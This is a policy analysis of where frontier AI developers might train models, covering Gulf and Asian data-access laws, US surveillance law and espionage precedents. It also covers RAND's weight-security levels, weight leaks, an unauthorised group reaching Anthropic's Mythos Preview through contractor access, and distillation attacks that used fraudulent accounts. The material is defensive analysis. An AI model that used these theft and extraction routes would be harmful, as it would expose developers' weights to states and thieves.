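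The China argument supports selling chips and AI services to the UAE more strongly than it supports training frontier models there. A developer could run released models in Abu Dhabi for Emirati customers and keep its unreleased ones elsewhere. The UAE would still have a reason to prefer American technology, and the developer would lose less if the models there were stolen.

Aschenbrenner objected to training the most advanced models in Middle Eastern dictatorships. He argued that it would make the weights easier to steal and let the host seize the machines in a crisis, and that even hinting at a seizure would give the host influence. He compared this with America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s and wanted the clusters located in the United States or close democratic allies.

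No theft of weights from a Gulf site has become public, but this is weak evidence that the sites are secure, because the largest has only just reached commissioning and would have held little worth stealing. The UAE does not appear to have threatened to seize anything. In 2026 the United States, a democracy, forced a developer to switch off a frontier model, so supporters of Gulf sites could fairly say that autocracies are not the only hosts that can interfere. But Anthropic could publicly criticise the letter it received and argue with officials, and it had earlier sued the Pentagon and won one of its cases. It would have had much less chance of doing this in Abu Dhabi.

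So far Iran has gained more leverage from the campus than the UAE has. It threatened an American company's future site to try to influence American military decisions. Brookings expects that concentrating hard-to-replace training clusters abroad could draw the United States into further commitments to defend them. Aschenbrenner's argument focused on what the host might do, but a developer also has to consider threats from the host's enemies.

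People who still favour the Gulf do not deny the danger. *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026), by an analyst at the Middle East Institute, opposes moving AI work out of the region in response to the strikes. The institute's own analysis argues that Iran tried and failed to frighten investors. DW quotes a similar view that the UAE still has the "energy, land and political will" to build at scale. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that Gulf governments have kept building. But their tenants may not be as committed, and OpenAI's hesitation over the lease suggests that at least one important tenant has doubts. OpenAI has not explained its hesitation, which might be due to the war, the price or the terms.

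A developer with a permitted site in America or France now seems to gain too little from the Gulf to justify training its newest model there. A developer that can't get power elsewhere has a better case for using the Gulf, especially for work it could lose without serious harm.

### China's intelligence and data laws

Few foreign developers could take their chips to China, so Chinese law matters more to a developer that rents from a Chinese operator outside China.

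Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". They must also keep secret whatever they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state-security agencies technical support, and the Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires internet companies to help with decryption. None of these laws lets a company challenge an intelligence request in an independent court.

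Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 matters. In 2018 Huawei relied on an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not let the government force Huawei to plant backdoors in its equipment and that the intelligence law did not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the text of the statutes mattered little because a Chinese company has no practical way to refuse the Communist Party. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, also thinks foreign critics put too much weight on Article 7. If Clarke is right, a favorable reading of the law would not protect a developer whose operator was Chinese.

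Suppose a developer rents a cluster in Malaysia from the local subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. Article 7 may not bind the subsidiary directly, because it is a Malaysian company, but it does bind the parent company and any administrators who are Chinese citizens. As the Manus case showed, Beijing can also put pressure on people in China over a business based elsewhere. Malaysian law might forbid the subsidiary to hand over the weights, but an administrator could secretly copy them and return to China before anyone noticed.

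There appears to be no public case of the Chinese government using Article 7 to obtain a foreign customer's data from a site abroad. The duty of secrecy would make such a case hard to discover, so the lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 also bars organisations and individuals in the country from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval (Article 36). A company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and can lose its business licence in a serious case.

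A Chinese laboratory with weights in Shanghai could cite Article 36 to refuse an American subpoena, though an American judge could still fine it if it had business in the United States. The article doesn't cover data stored in Malaysia, so it wouldn't protect the developer renting there. It also wouldn't protect anyone from the Chinese government's own demands.

### Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and India

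Other Asian countries widen a developer's choice of legal systems, but most could not yet power a very large training site. The table compares all seven countries.

| Country | Who authorises access to data | Independent review | State's role as owner | Exposure to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Prosecutors and state security | Weak | National security adviser controls G42 | Iran struck data centres in 2026 |
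| Saudi Arabia | Prosecutors and state security | Weak | Crown prince chairs Humain | Within range of Iranian drones |
| China | Police and state security | None for intelligence requests | Owns the main telecoms companies | High in a war over Taiwan |
| Japan | Judges | Courts, and a commission for network monitoring | Small | High in a war over Taiwan or Korea |
| Singapore | Police and prosecutors | Courts, mostly afterwards | Large stakes in some operators | Low |
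| Malaysia | Magistrates, police and prosecutors | Courts, mostly afterwards | Stakes in some operators | Low |
| India | Senior officials | A committee of officials, and courts afterwards | Small | Depends on distance from Pakistan |

Japan has the strongest judicial control of the seven. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant, and a 2025 reform lets them use one to order a company to supply electronic data and keep quiet about it for up to a year. Another 2025 law lets the government collect and analyse some cross-border internet traffic to detect cyberattacks, with oversight by an independent commission. The law is meant to exclude the content of messages. Japan appears to have no equivalent of Britain's technical capability notice. Its main drawback is its location, because American bases in Japan would be obvious targets in a war over Taiwan or Korea, and both China and North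 Korea have missiles that can reach them. A developer could reduce the danger by building far from the bases, but a blockade would still threaten the imported fuel that Japan's power stations need.

Singapore is safer from attack but gives its police more freedom. They can search a computer during an investigation without a judge's warrant. With the public prosecutor's authorisation they can also demand the means to decrypt data, and anyone who refuses faces up to three years in prison. Temasek, the state investment company, has large stakes in data-centre owners such as Singtel and Keppel. Singapore's courts are much better regarded than the Gulf's in commercial disputes, so a developer could probably enforce its lease there. The country has too little land and power for a frontier site, though it may suit a regional office or a backup.

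Malaysian police can demand passwords and encryption keys during a search. The public prosecutor can authorise interception without a judge, and in a public emergency the government can take temporary control of a communications company's network. Malaysia's data-protection law does not bind the federal or state governments. War is a smaller concern than American export policy, because American officials have long suspected that restricted chips reach China through Malaysia. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips. A developer leaving the country might therefore need permission from both the American and Malaysian governments to take its hardware.

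India has the broadest written power to demand decryption among these four countries. Section 69 of its Information Technology Act lets the central and state governments order the interception or decryption of information on any computer, for reasons that include security, public order and criminal investigation. A senior home-ministry official normally issues the order, and a committee of other officials reviews it. Anyone in charge of the computer must provide technical help or risk up to seven years in prison. This duty could apply to an Indian engineer who can log in to a running cluster.

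India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025, so a developer has to consider where in India it would build. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, is planning a very large AI campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat, a state that borders Pakistan. Google has chosen Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, well over 1,000 kilometres from the border. Section 69 of the Information Technology Act applies in both places, but a cheap drone launched from Pakistan is a much more realistic threat to Jamnagar than to Visakhapatnam.

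## Spying without a legal order

Intelligence services spy when they have no power to give an order, when they expect a company to resist, or when they don't want the company to know what they are after. For example, Indian law lets officials order an engineer in India to decrypt a file. China, Pakistan and the United States have no such power over that engineer, but any of them could try to recruit him.

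Brookings notes that intelligence services have targeted foreign telecommunications and data infrastructure for decades. It thinks a frontier training site differs from those earlier targets in how much value sits in one building and how quickly a loss could put a country at a strategic disadvantage.

### Which routes depend on the country

RAND's 2024 study of model weights was the first systematic public account of how someone might steal them. The researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 methods in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords to seizing the site by military force, and looked for real examples of each. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

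RAND did not sort the routes by country, but for most of them it is fairly clear whether the site's location matters. Location matters a great deal for physical entry, because the host state's security service can send officers in as inspectors or electricians, and the local police will not arrest them. A foreign service has to get its people into the country, past the guards and out again.

The host also has more influence over local staff, because they and their families live under its laws. In the Gulf, most data-centre workers are probably foreigners, and the authorities can withdraw their residence permits.

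Equipment passes through ports, customs sheds and contractors' warehouses before it reaches the site, and someone could tamper with it at any of them. Choosing another country changes who handles the equipment on the last part of its journey, but it doesn't prevent tampering at the factory, since a site in Texas and a site in Norway may get their chips from the same production line.

The risk of cable tapping depends on the whole route between the training site and the developer's offices. Traffic from Norway to California may pass through Denmark or Britain, whose intelligence services could also tap it.

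Remote intrusion depends much less on where the model is trained. A hacker in Shanghai can exploit the same software flaw in Texas as in Norway. The developer's researchers mostly work at head office, so an intelligence service that wants to bribe or threaten one will look there, wherever the data centre is. Copying a model through its public answers requires only an account.

Attackers can also combine routes. A remote intruder who can't get through a site's outer defences may succeed if a local contractor first connects a device inside. A host government that would never risk a break-in might still provide that kind of help, or sell it to another government.

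### American spying at home and abroad

An American developer that moves its training abroad may have less legal protection from spying by its own government. FISA, the law that created the secret surveillance court, mainly governs collection inside the United States. Executive Order 12333, signed in 1981, governs most collection abroad and does not require court approval. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that repealing Section 702 of FISA does not affect this order.

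*Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (Liu, 2023) explains that whether the NSA needed a court order could once depend on where it collected messages. Before 2008, for example, it generally needed an order to collect the international messages of an American engineer in Oslo from a cable in New Jersey, but not from a cable in Norway.

Congress changed this in 2008 by adding Sections 703 and 704 to FISA. Section 703 covered electronic surveillance and the collection of stored data where FISA would traditionally have required an order, which in practice meant collection inside the United States. Section 704 covered other methods, such as searching a house abroad, that would require a warrant if police used them at home. Under both, the surveillance court had to find probable cause that the targeted American was outside the country and was a foreign power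 or its agent.

The repeal of June 2026 removed Sections 703 and 704 along with Section 702. Orders under Sections 703 and 704 lasted only 90 days (Joel, 2023, *The Expiration Date on Privacy Protections for Americans Abroad*), so even those already in force must have expired by about 10 September. Collection against foreigners under Section 702 has therefore outlasted the court's protection of Americans abroad.

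Section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333 now fills the gap. The Attorney General must find probable cause that the American is an agent of a foreign power. This is much the same test as before, but as Joel points out, a political appointee now applies it instead of a judge. The Constitution adds little protection, because a federal appeals court held in 2008 that searches of Americans abroad must be reasonable but do not need a warrant. The case concerned Wadih El Hage, an American in Kenya whose phones the government tapped and whose home it searched.

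The Attorney General's approval permits an agency to spy but does not require companies to help. If the NSA needs an American cloud company's help to target an American abroad, it still has to go to the surveillance court, where it must now meet FISA's older and stricter requirements.

### Whether an American company is protected abroad

An American company remains a "U.S. person" under FISA even if it owns machines in Norway. The Attorney General could approve spying on such a company only with probable cause to believe it was a foreign power's agent, which would be hard to show for an ordinary AI laboratory.

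The Defense Department's intelligence rules have long treated a company incorporated abroad as foreign, even when an American company owns all of it. A separate federal rule on data transfers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, similarly treats a foreign branch of an American company as American, but not a subsidiary organised under a foreign country's law. An American developer that puts its cluster in a Norwegian subsidiary may therefore make the holder of its weights a permissible target for American intelligence agencies, which it would avoid by using a branch.

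A Norwegian operator is also foreign, so the NSA could target it and in the process collect data belonging to its customer, an American developer. If the developer were the real target, the NSA would still need the Attorney General's approval. The developer would have no way to find out whether the agency was targeting it or the operator.

FISA still protects some communications wherever the NSA intercepts them. The agency generally needs a court order to deliberately target the messages of an engineer in San Francisco, even if it collects them by tapping a cable in Norway. This rule probably doesn't cover a weight file stored on a Norwegian server.

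Building the site in the United States does not guarantee that American agencies will follow the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts how the Bush administration collected international communications outside FISA after September 2001 because it considered the law's procedures too burdensome. The programme became public only in 2005. Agencies that want to spy on an American site are at least supposed to go through a court, and officials who avoid it risk a scandal.

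For a French developer, the comparison is almost reversed. The NSA can hack the developer's machines in France without a court order or probable cause if it follows the executive branch's own rules. The 2022 executive order that restricts commercial spying also lets individuals complain, first to an official and then to a review body whose members the Attorney General selects. If the developer trained in Virginia through an American subsidiary, the subsidiary would be a U.S. person with some protection from NSA hacking, but prosecutors could subpoena it.

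### The tap on Google's and Yahoo's private links

In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ had secretly tapped the private cables connecting Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. The report relied on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. An unnamed telecommunications company had given the agencies access. In the 30 days ending in early January 2013, the programme sent more than 181 million new records to NSA headquarters.

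Google encrypted traffic between its users and its servers but had not finished encrypting the links between its own data centres, where the agencies collected the data. The NSA could already legally get users' data from both companies through Section 702 directives. Collecting abroad as well let it gather far more without the surveillance court's supervision, although the agency denied using the executive order to get around FISA.

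Both companies were American, but that did not protect their networks, because the NSA wanted their foreign users' messages. The British involvement also matters to a developer considering an allied host, because the host's intelligence service may help the developer's own government spy on the developer, and neither has to tell the developer.

The two companies responded by encrypting the links, which a developer that splits a training run between countries can do from the start.

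### The NSA's use of Danish cables

In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and several European news organisations reported that the NSA had used its partnership with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on Denmark's neighbours. According to the reports, between 2012 and 2014 the NSA searched traffic from cables passing through Denmark for the telephone numbers of politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway, including Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor. The Danish service had completed an internal investigation of the matter in 2015.

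DR reported in 2020 that the NSA also searched the cables for information about Danish ministries and European defence companies while Denmark was choosing a new fighter aircraft. Denmark chose the American F-35. If the report is right, the NSA used a host country's cables to collect information about that country's government and about an American company's foreign competitors.

The evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources describing secret documents. A Danish commission investigated related accusations against the intelligence service and in December 2021 found no grounds for criticism, but most of its report is secret.

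The case suggests that a friendly host may not control what its partners do with the access it gives them. It also shows why a developer with a site in Sweden or Norway has to consider the countries its cables cross. A French developer could choose Sweden for its narrow surveillance law, and the NSA could still read its unencrypted traffic in Denmark.

### Crypto AG and Swiss neutrality

For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

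A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. Swiss intelligence later used this knowledge for its own work. The inquiry held the Swiss authorities partly responsible.

Crypto AG sold encryption machines and did not run data centres, so it is only loosely comparable to a training site. But a developer renting from a Swiss operator has a similar problem, because the company register may not reveal who controls the operator. Swiss neutrality did not prevent the spying, and it made Crypto AG's customers less suspicious. A developer is safer if it uses encryption that outside experts can inspect and does not let the operator supply both the encryption and the keys.

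### RAND's five security levels

RAND also set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard security products and access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers in guarded buildings, with copies monitored |
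| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and software that lets them use the weights without easily copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers of defence |

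Limiting outgoing data works because weight files are large. A thief could send 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take more than 18 days, which would give the security team time to notice. A training run split between sites can't limit the cables between them this way, because the sites exchange about 2 terabytes after every step.

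Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed most about the top two levels. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 was enough against any attacker to the view that nothing could seriously hinder the best intelligence services.

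In 2024 RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what SL5 requires of AI data centres.

Training methods are harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal training methods, many of which involve people. Their main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few employees know a complete method. Against the most capable states, a developer might also have to restrict travel, remote work and communication. Those restrictions would apply mainly to researchers at head office, so moving the chips would not make them easier.

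### How secure developers are now

Developers appear to be at about SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article. At that level, they should stop criminals and most insiders but not well-resourced states. IAPS's *After Mythos* describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 does not cover protection against state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

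These are outsiders' judgements and a company's description of itself, because no developer publishes enough detail for anyone to check its level. In the full text of its 2026 study, RAND writes only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

There appears to be no public case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights from a data centre. The known incidents happened in other ways:

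- In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them online. RAND counts this as one of the most capable models of its time. A customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.
- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.
- In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.
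- In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. This happened on the day Anthropic began its limited release. Using a model in this way is less serious than copying its weights, but the group got past the restrictions on who could use it.

None of these incidents depended on the country where the chips were. That may be partly because companies and courts are more likely to expose a careless customer or a disloyal employee than to expose a foreign intelligence service. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. The public record is good evidence that remote and human routes work, but it does little to show that site-based spying is rare.

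### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused six companies based in China of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. The companies targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies called the campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as quoted in Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

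Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the developer has to detect patterns across many accounts.

Developers can block suspicious accounts, but a rival may instead buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop. It also reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

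Distillation does not give the rival the original weights, and the copy may be weaker. It can still be valuable because, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, it is a way to learn how a model reasons as well as what it answers. Moving the training site does not change this risk. Keeping a model unreleased reduces it, but outsiders who want the model then have to steal it from the developer's systems or staff, so site security matters more.

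### Whether security spending matters more than the country

One view is that a developer should worry less about which country it trains in and more about its security budget. On this view, a carefully run site in Norway is safer from Chinese hackers than a careless one in Texas. The known incidents support this, since better control of accounts, contractors and staff might have prevented most of them. A developer can buy many of the measures up to SL3 in any country with good engineers and reliable police.

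The opposing view is that a hostile host government can defeat most of the security measures a developer pays for. It can pressure the guards, intercept deliveries and send its own officers into the building. RAND accepts part of this argument. RAND mostly assumes in its analysis that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, and it warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" where intelligence services have a history of operating on their own soil. The highest security level may also require help from a government's security agencies, which in Abu Dhabi might be the same agencies the developer was trying to keep out.

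Both views can be right, at different levels of security. At SL3, a capable state can probably get in remotely, so moving to a safer country closes some routes but leaves the easiest ones open. Spending on security should come first. As a developer approaches SL4 or SL5, remote attacks become much harder, and the remaining routes increasingly involve the building, its suppliers and its staff. The host country has most influence over those, so the choice of country matters more.

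A training site takes years to build and may run for many more, so its owner should choose a country based on the security level it expects to need later. A developer at SL3 would still be exposed to Chinese hackers if it moved from Abu Dhabi to Sweden. But if a developer had paid for SL4 and then built in Abu Dhabi, it would be relying on the Emirati government not to use the access that comes with controlling the territory.

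## Treaties, ownership structures and encryption that limit exposure

A developer can reduce its reliance on the host government's restraint. Its home state can negotiate a treaty that bars the host's officials from the building, and the developer can arrange ownership and encryption so that an order to the operator yields no readable data. The table shows how each safeguard affects four of the five exposures. It omits the fifth, physical attack, because none of these safeguards would prevent it.

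| Safeguard | Compelled disclosure | Compelled assistance | Stoppage or seizure by the host | Covert collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or host-state law | Less from the host | Less from the host | Less, while the host keeps its promise | Little change |
| Moving data abroad | Less from the old country, more from the new one | Less from the old country, more from the new one | Depends on the new host | Depends on the new host |
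| Locally owned operator | Less from other countries | Less from other countries | Little change | Updates and support remain a route |
| Keeping less data | Less to disclose | Little change | No change | Less to steal |
| Keys abroad, or split between countries | Less for stored files | Little change during training | Seized disks are unreadable | Less for stored files |
| Confidential computing | Less through the operator | Less through the operator | No change | Less, except from people who can reach the chips |

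### Estonia's data embassy

In 2007 cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia later decided to keep a copy of its most important records in a data embassy. This is a data centre in a host state that a treaty or statute places wholly or partly under another state's law. The 1961 Vienna Convention protects ordinary embassies, but it was unclear whether it would cover servers. Laura Kask, who worked on the project, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court.

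Estonia therefore signed a separate treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017. The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) bars Luxembourg's officials from searching or requisitioning the premises. They may enter only with Estonia's consent, which they can presume in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment is immune from all legal process, the data count as state archives, and Estonia may use any encryption it likes. Monaco launched a similar site in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

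The treaty gives no immunity to people. If a developer had the same terms, the host's police could not enter the building, but they could still pressure an administrator who lived nearby.

### Whether a private company's model could qualify

The Luxembourg treaty protects only data that Estonia stores and equipment that Estonia owns, so a private developer's weights would not qualify. In *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, finds such agreements between governments of little use to businesses. Yeong also explains that the host's law still applies inside an embassy, despite the common belief that an embassy is foreign soil. The host only promises not to enter, search or prosecute in certain cases.

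The developer's home state could get around the problem by owning the machines and the weights on them. But an American developer that agreed to this would give its own government a legal claim to the model, which it might want to avoid even more than a search by Norwegian authorities.

A new treaty could instead protect a named company's model. The oil industry has a precedent. Around 2000, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey signed agreements with a BP-led consortium for a pipeline from Baku to the Mediterranean. The agreements took priority over most conflicting national law and let the private owners take disputes to arbitration. All three governments badly wanted the pipeline, and a developer offering to spend $40 billion in a small country might have similar bargaining power.

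Bahrain already has a law that covers private companies. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Bahrain Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018) applies to foreign customers of cloud services in the country. It protects their software, their data and any "computational results" they derive from the service, a phrase that fairly describes newly trained weights. The courts and authorities of the customer's home state have exclusive jurisdiction over this material, but only if Bahrain's cabinet has designated both that state and the data centre.

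Under the decree, if the United States were a designated state, an American court could order the operator in Bahrain to disclose an American developer's weights, and Bahrain's authorities would have to enforce the order once it was final. The developer would be safer from Bahraini orders but more exposed to American ones. Yeong also warns that Bahrain might set aside its own law while the foreign state could not or would not enforce its law there. Perhaps neither country's authorities would then properly investigate a theft of weights.

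In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a broader scheme in its draft Global AI Hub Law. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would host a foreign government's own data, much like Estonia's site. An extended hub would let a foreign operator work under foreign law, if the two governments had an agreement. In a virtual hub, a service provider would host private customers' material under the law of the customer's home country.

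A developer could probably use an extended or virtual hub. In a virtual hub, though, Saudi authorities could "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the material might harm the kingdom or another state. A model that can find software vulnerabilities would easily meet that test. The kingdom has not enacted the draft law, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide from the international law firm CMS.

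### What happens if the host breaks its promise

If Luxembourg broke its treaty with Estonia, Estonia could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would bind both countries. A private developer protected by a similar treaty could only ask its home state to bring a case, and that state might have other priorities.

Many investment treaties let a company claim compensation directly from a host government that takes its property, but the company may struggle to collect the money. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, and Russia refused to pay. Compensation would also do little for a developer whose weights the government had already copied.

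A host can also end the arrangement lawfully. Luxembourg must give 24 months' notice, roughly the time a developer would need to build a replacement site. Bahrain can drop a country from its scheme but must continue protection for at least 120 days, and the Saudi draft sets the same minimum. In 120 days a developer could copy its weights elsewhere and wipe the machines, but it could not find another site for a gigawatt of chips. The Saudi cabinet could also cancel an arrangement to protect national security.

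The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, is meant to make such agreements easier to negotiate. Its framework covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. Several of its suggestions would suit a developer. The host would allow encryption without giving any intermediary the keys, the parties would log every request for access, and the tenant could move its work elsewhere. Time-limited guarantees could also stop a surge in the host's own demand from taking the tenant's computing power. The framework is not binding and is intended mainly for governments that need capacity abroad.

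The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that a host government's guarantees to a tenant may not cover access by the cloud provider, embargoes or decisions about who gets computing power. The institute, whose largest donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of the cloud company Oracle, favours digital embassies but considers it uncertain whether their legal guarantees would hold under pressure. Nighat's *Data embassies* (2026) is more sceptical and notes that even Estonia's project relied on private companies, including Microsoft and Dell EMC.

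A treaty is most credible when the host country would lose something by breaking it, as the UAE would if the United States responded by cutting off its chip supply.

### Swift's move out of the United States

A developer that fears one country's orders can move its data to another. Swift, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, used to keep copies in both Europe and the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly subpoenaed the American copies to trace terrorist funding. American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006.

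Swift announced a new system the following year, and since January 2010 it has processed and stored messages within its European zone only in its European and Swiss data centres. AICGS (2011), a Washington research institute that studies Germany, says this took away the subpoena power that the United States had on its own soil. The Treasury might still have argued that Swift's American office could retrieve the European data, and so had possession, custody or control of it. But that would have meant an open legal fight with European governments whose help the Treasury wanted.

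The EU and the United States negotiated instead. The European Commission (2010) proposed an agreement because a "significant volume" of the data the Treasury had been receiving was no longer in the United States. The European Parliament had rejected an interim deal that February, but it adopted a revised one on 8 July, according to Swift's *EU reaches political accord on EU-US Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Agreement* (2010). The Treasury now sends its requests to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks them before Swift has to comply. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* says the agreement excludes data from SEPA, the system for ordinary euro payments.

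Moving the data replaced secret subpoenas with requests that a European body reviews, and it put some payments outside the programme. American investigators could still obtain the rest because European governments also wanted the intelligence. A developer that moved its weights from Virginia to France could end up in the same position if France later agreed to share access. Moving data also does not prevent spying. In September 2013 Der Spiegel reported, based on Edward Snowden's documents, that the NSA had also been collecting data from Swift's network.

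### Kaspersky's move to Switzerland

In 2018, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky began moving the storage and processing of some customers' data from Russia to Zurich to reassure foreign governments, starting with European users and later including Americans. It also opened centres where officials could inspect its source code.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans and, from the end of September, from sending updates to existing US customers. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government still had jurisdiction over the company and could make it misuse its access to customers' computers, for example through an update. Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on geopolitics and theoretical concerns rather than evidence about its products.

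Storing data in Zurich did not resolve the US Commerce Department's objection to Kaspersky, because the parent company and many of the engineers were still in Russia. A Chinese developer that trained in Norway but kept its headquarters in Beijing would have the same problem. Although foreign customers could verify where its chips were, Chinese officials could still give orders to the people who wrote its code.

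### Local companies running American software

A developer can also choose an operator with no foreign parent. Chander (2025) reports in *The National Security Internet* that a growing number of governments require data to be stored locally on servers that local companies own and operate, with immunity from foreign jurisdiction. This is difficult because the best cloud software is mostly American.

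Microsoft tried to solve this in Germany in 2016. It supplied the software for two data centres, in Frankfurt and Magdeburg, while T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, controlled access to customers' data as trustee. Microsoft's engineers could see that data only with permission from the customer or T-Systems, and T-Systems supervised their access. If an American court ordered Microsoft to produce a German customer's files, Microsoft could answer that it was unable to get them.

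No American court appears to have tested that argument. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud, lacked some of its features and did not connect easily to it. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in October 2021.

French companies have revived the idea with more local ownership. Thales, a defence company, controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. Both ventures sought SecNumCloud, a certificate from France's cybersecurity agency, and S3NS obtained it in December 2025. The certificate limits ownership by shareholders from outside the EU to 24 percent each and 39 percent together, and requires protection from foreign laws that apply across borders.

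A locally controlled cloud has no American parent that a court could fine, but updates are still a weakness. Google and Microsoft write the software, and an American agency could try to make them insert a hidden flaw. Local staff can test each update before installing it, which should catch crude tampering but probably not one well-disguised error among millions of lines of code. The agency could also forbid further updates. The cloud would keep running, but hackers would gradually find flaws that nobody could repair.

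Technical support can also expose data. When local engineers can't fix a fault, they may have to send technical records to the American company or let its staff watch their screens. The records can contain fragments of whatever the machine was processing. A contract can require local staff to remove sensitive material first, though this slows repairs.

Local ownership also protects less if the operator does business abroad. CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* recounts a case involving OVHcloud, a French company. In September 2025 an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary to provide police with account data linked to servers in France, Britain and Australia. The subsidiary had argued that it could not get the data and that disclosure would break French law. OVHcloud has applied for judicial review.

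Neither S3NS nor Bleu was designed for frontier training, and a developer may not need most of their cloud software. The developer could rent bare-metal servers from a local company and install its own software, which would avoid many of the updates but not those for the chips.

### Keeping less data

A developer can limit its exposure by keeping less data at the training site. A training run regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume after a fault. The developer can delete old checkpoints on a fixed schedule so that nobody can seize or subpoena them later. It can also keep customers' conversations off the site and send only the code that the run needs.

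Deleting old checkpoints and other data the developer no longer needs is inexpensive and leaves less for any government to demand or any spy to steal. The main limit is that the developer has to keep the current weights until training ends. It must also stop deleting relevant material once it expects a lawsuit, as OpenAI found with its ChatGPT logs. Researchers may object too, because they use old checkpoints to work out when a model learned something or where a run went wrong.

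### Keeping the keys in other countries

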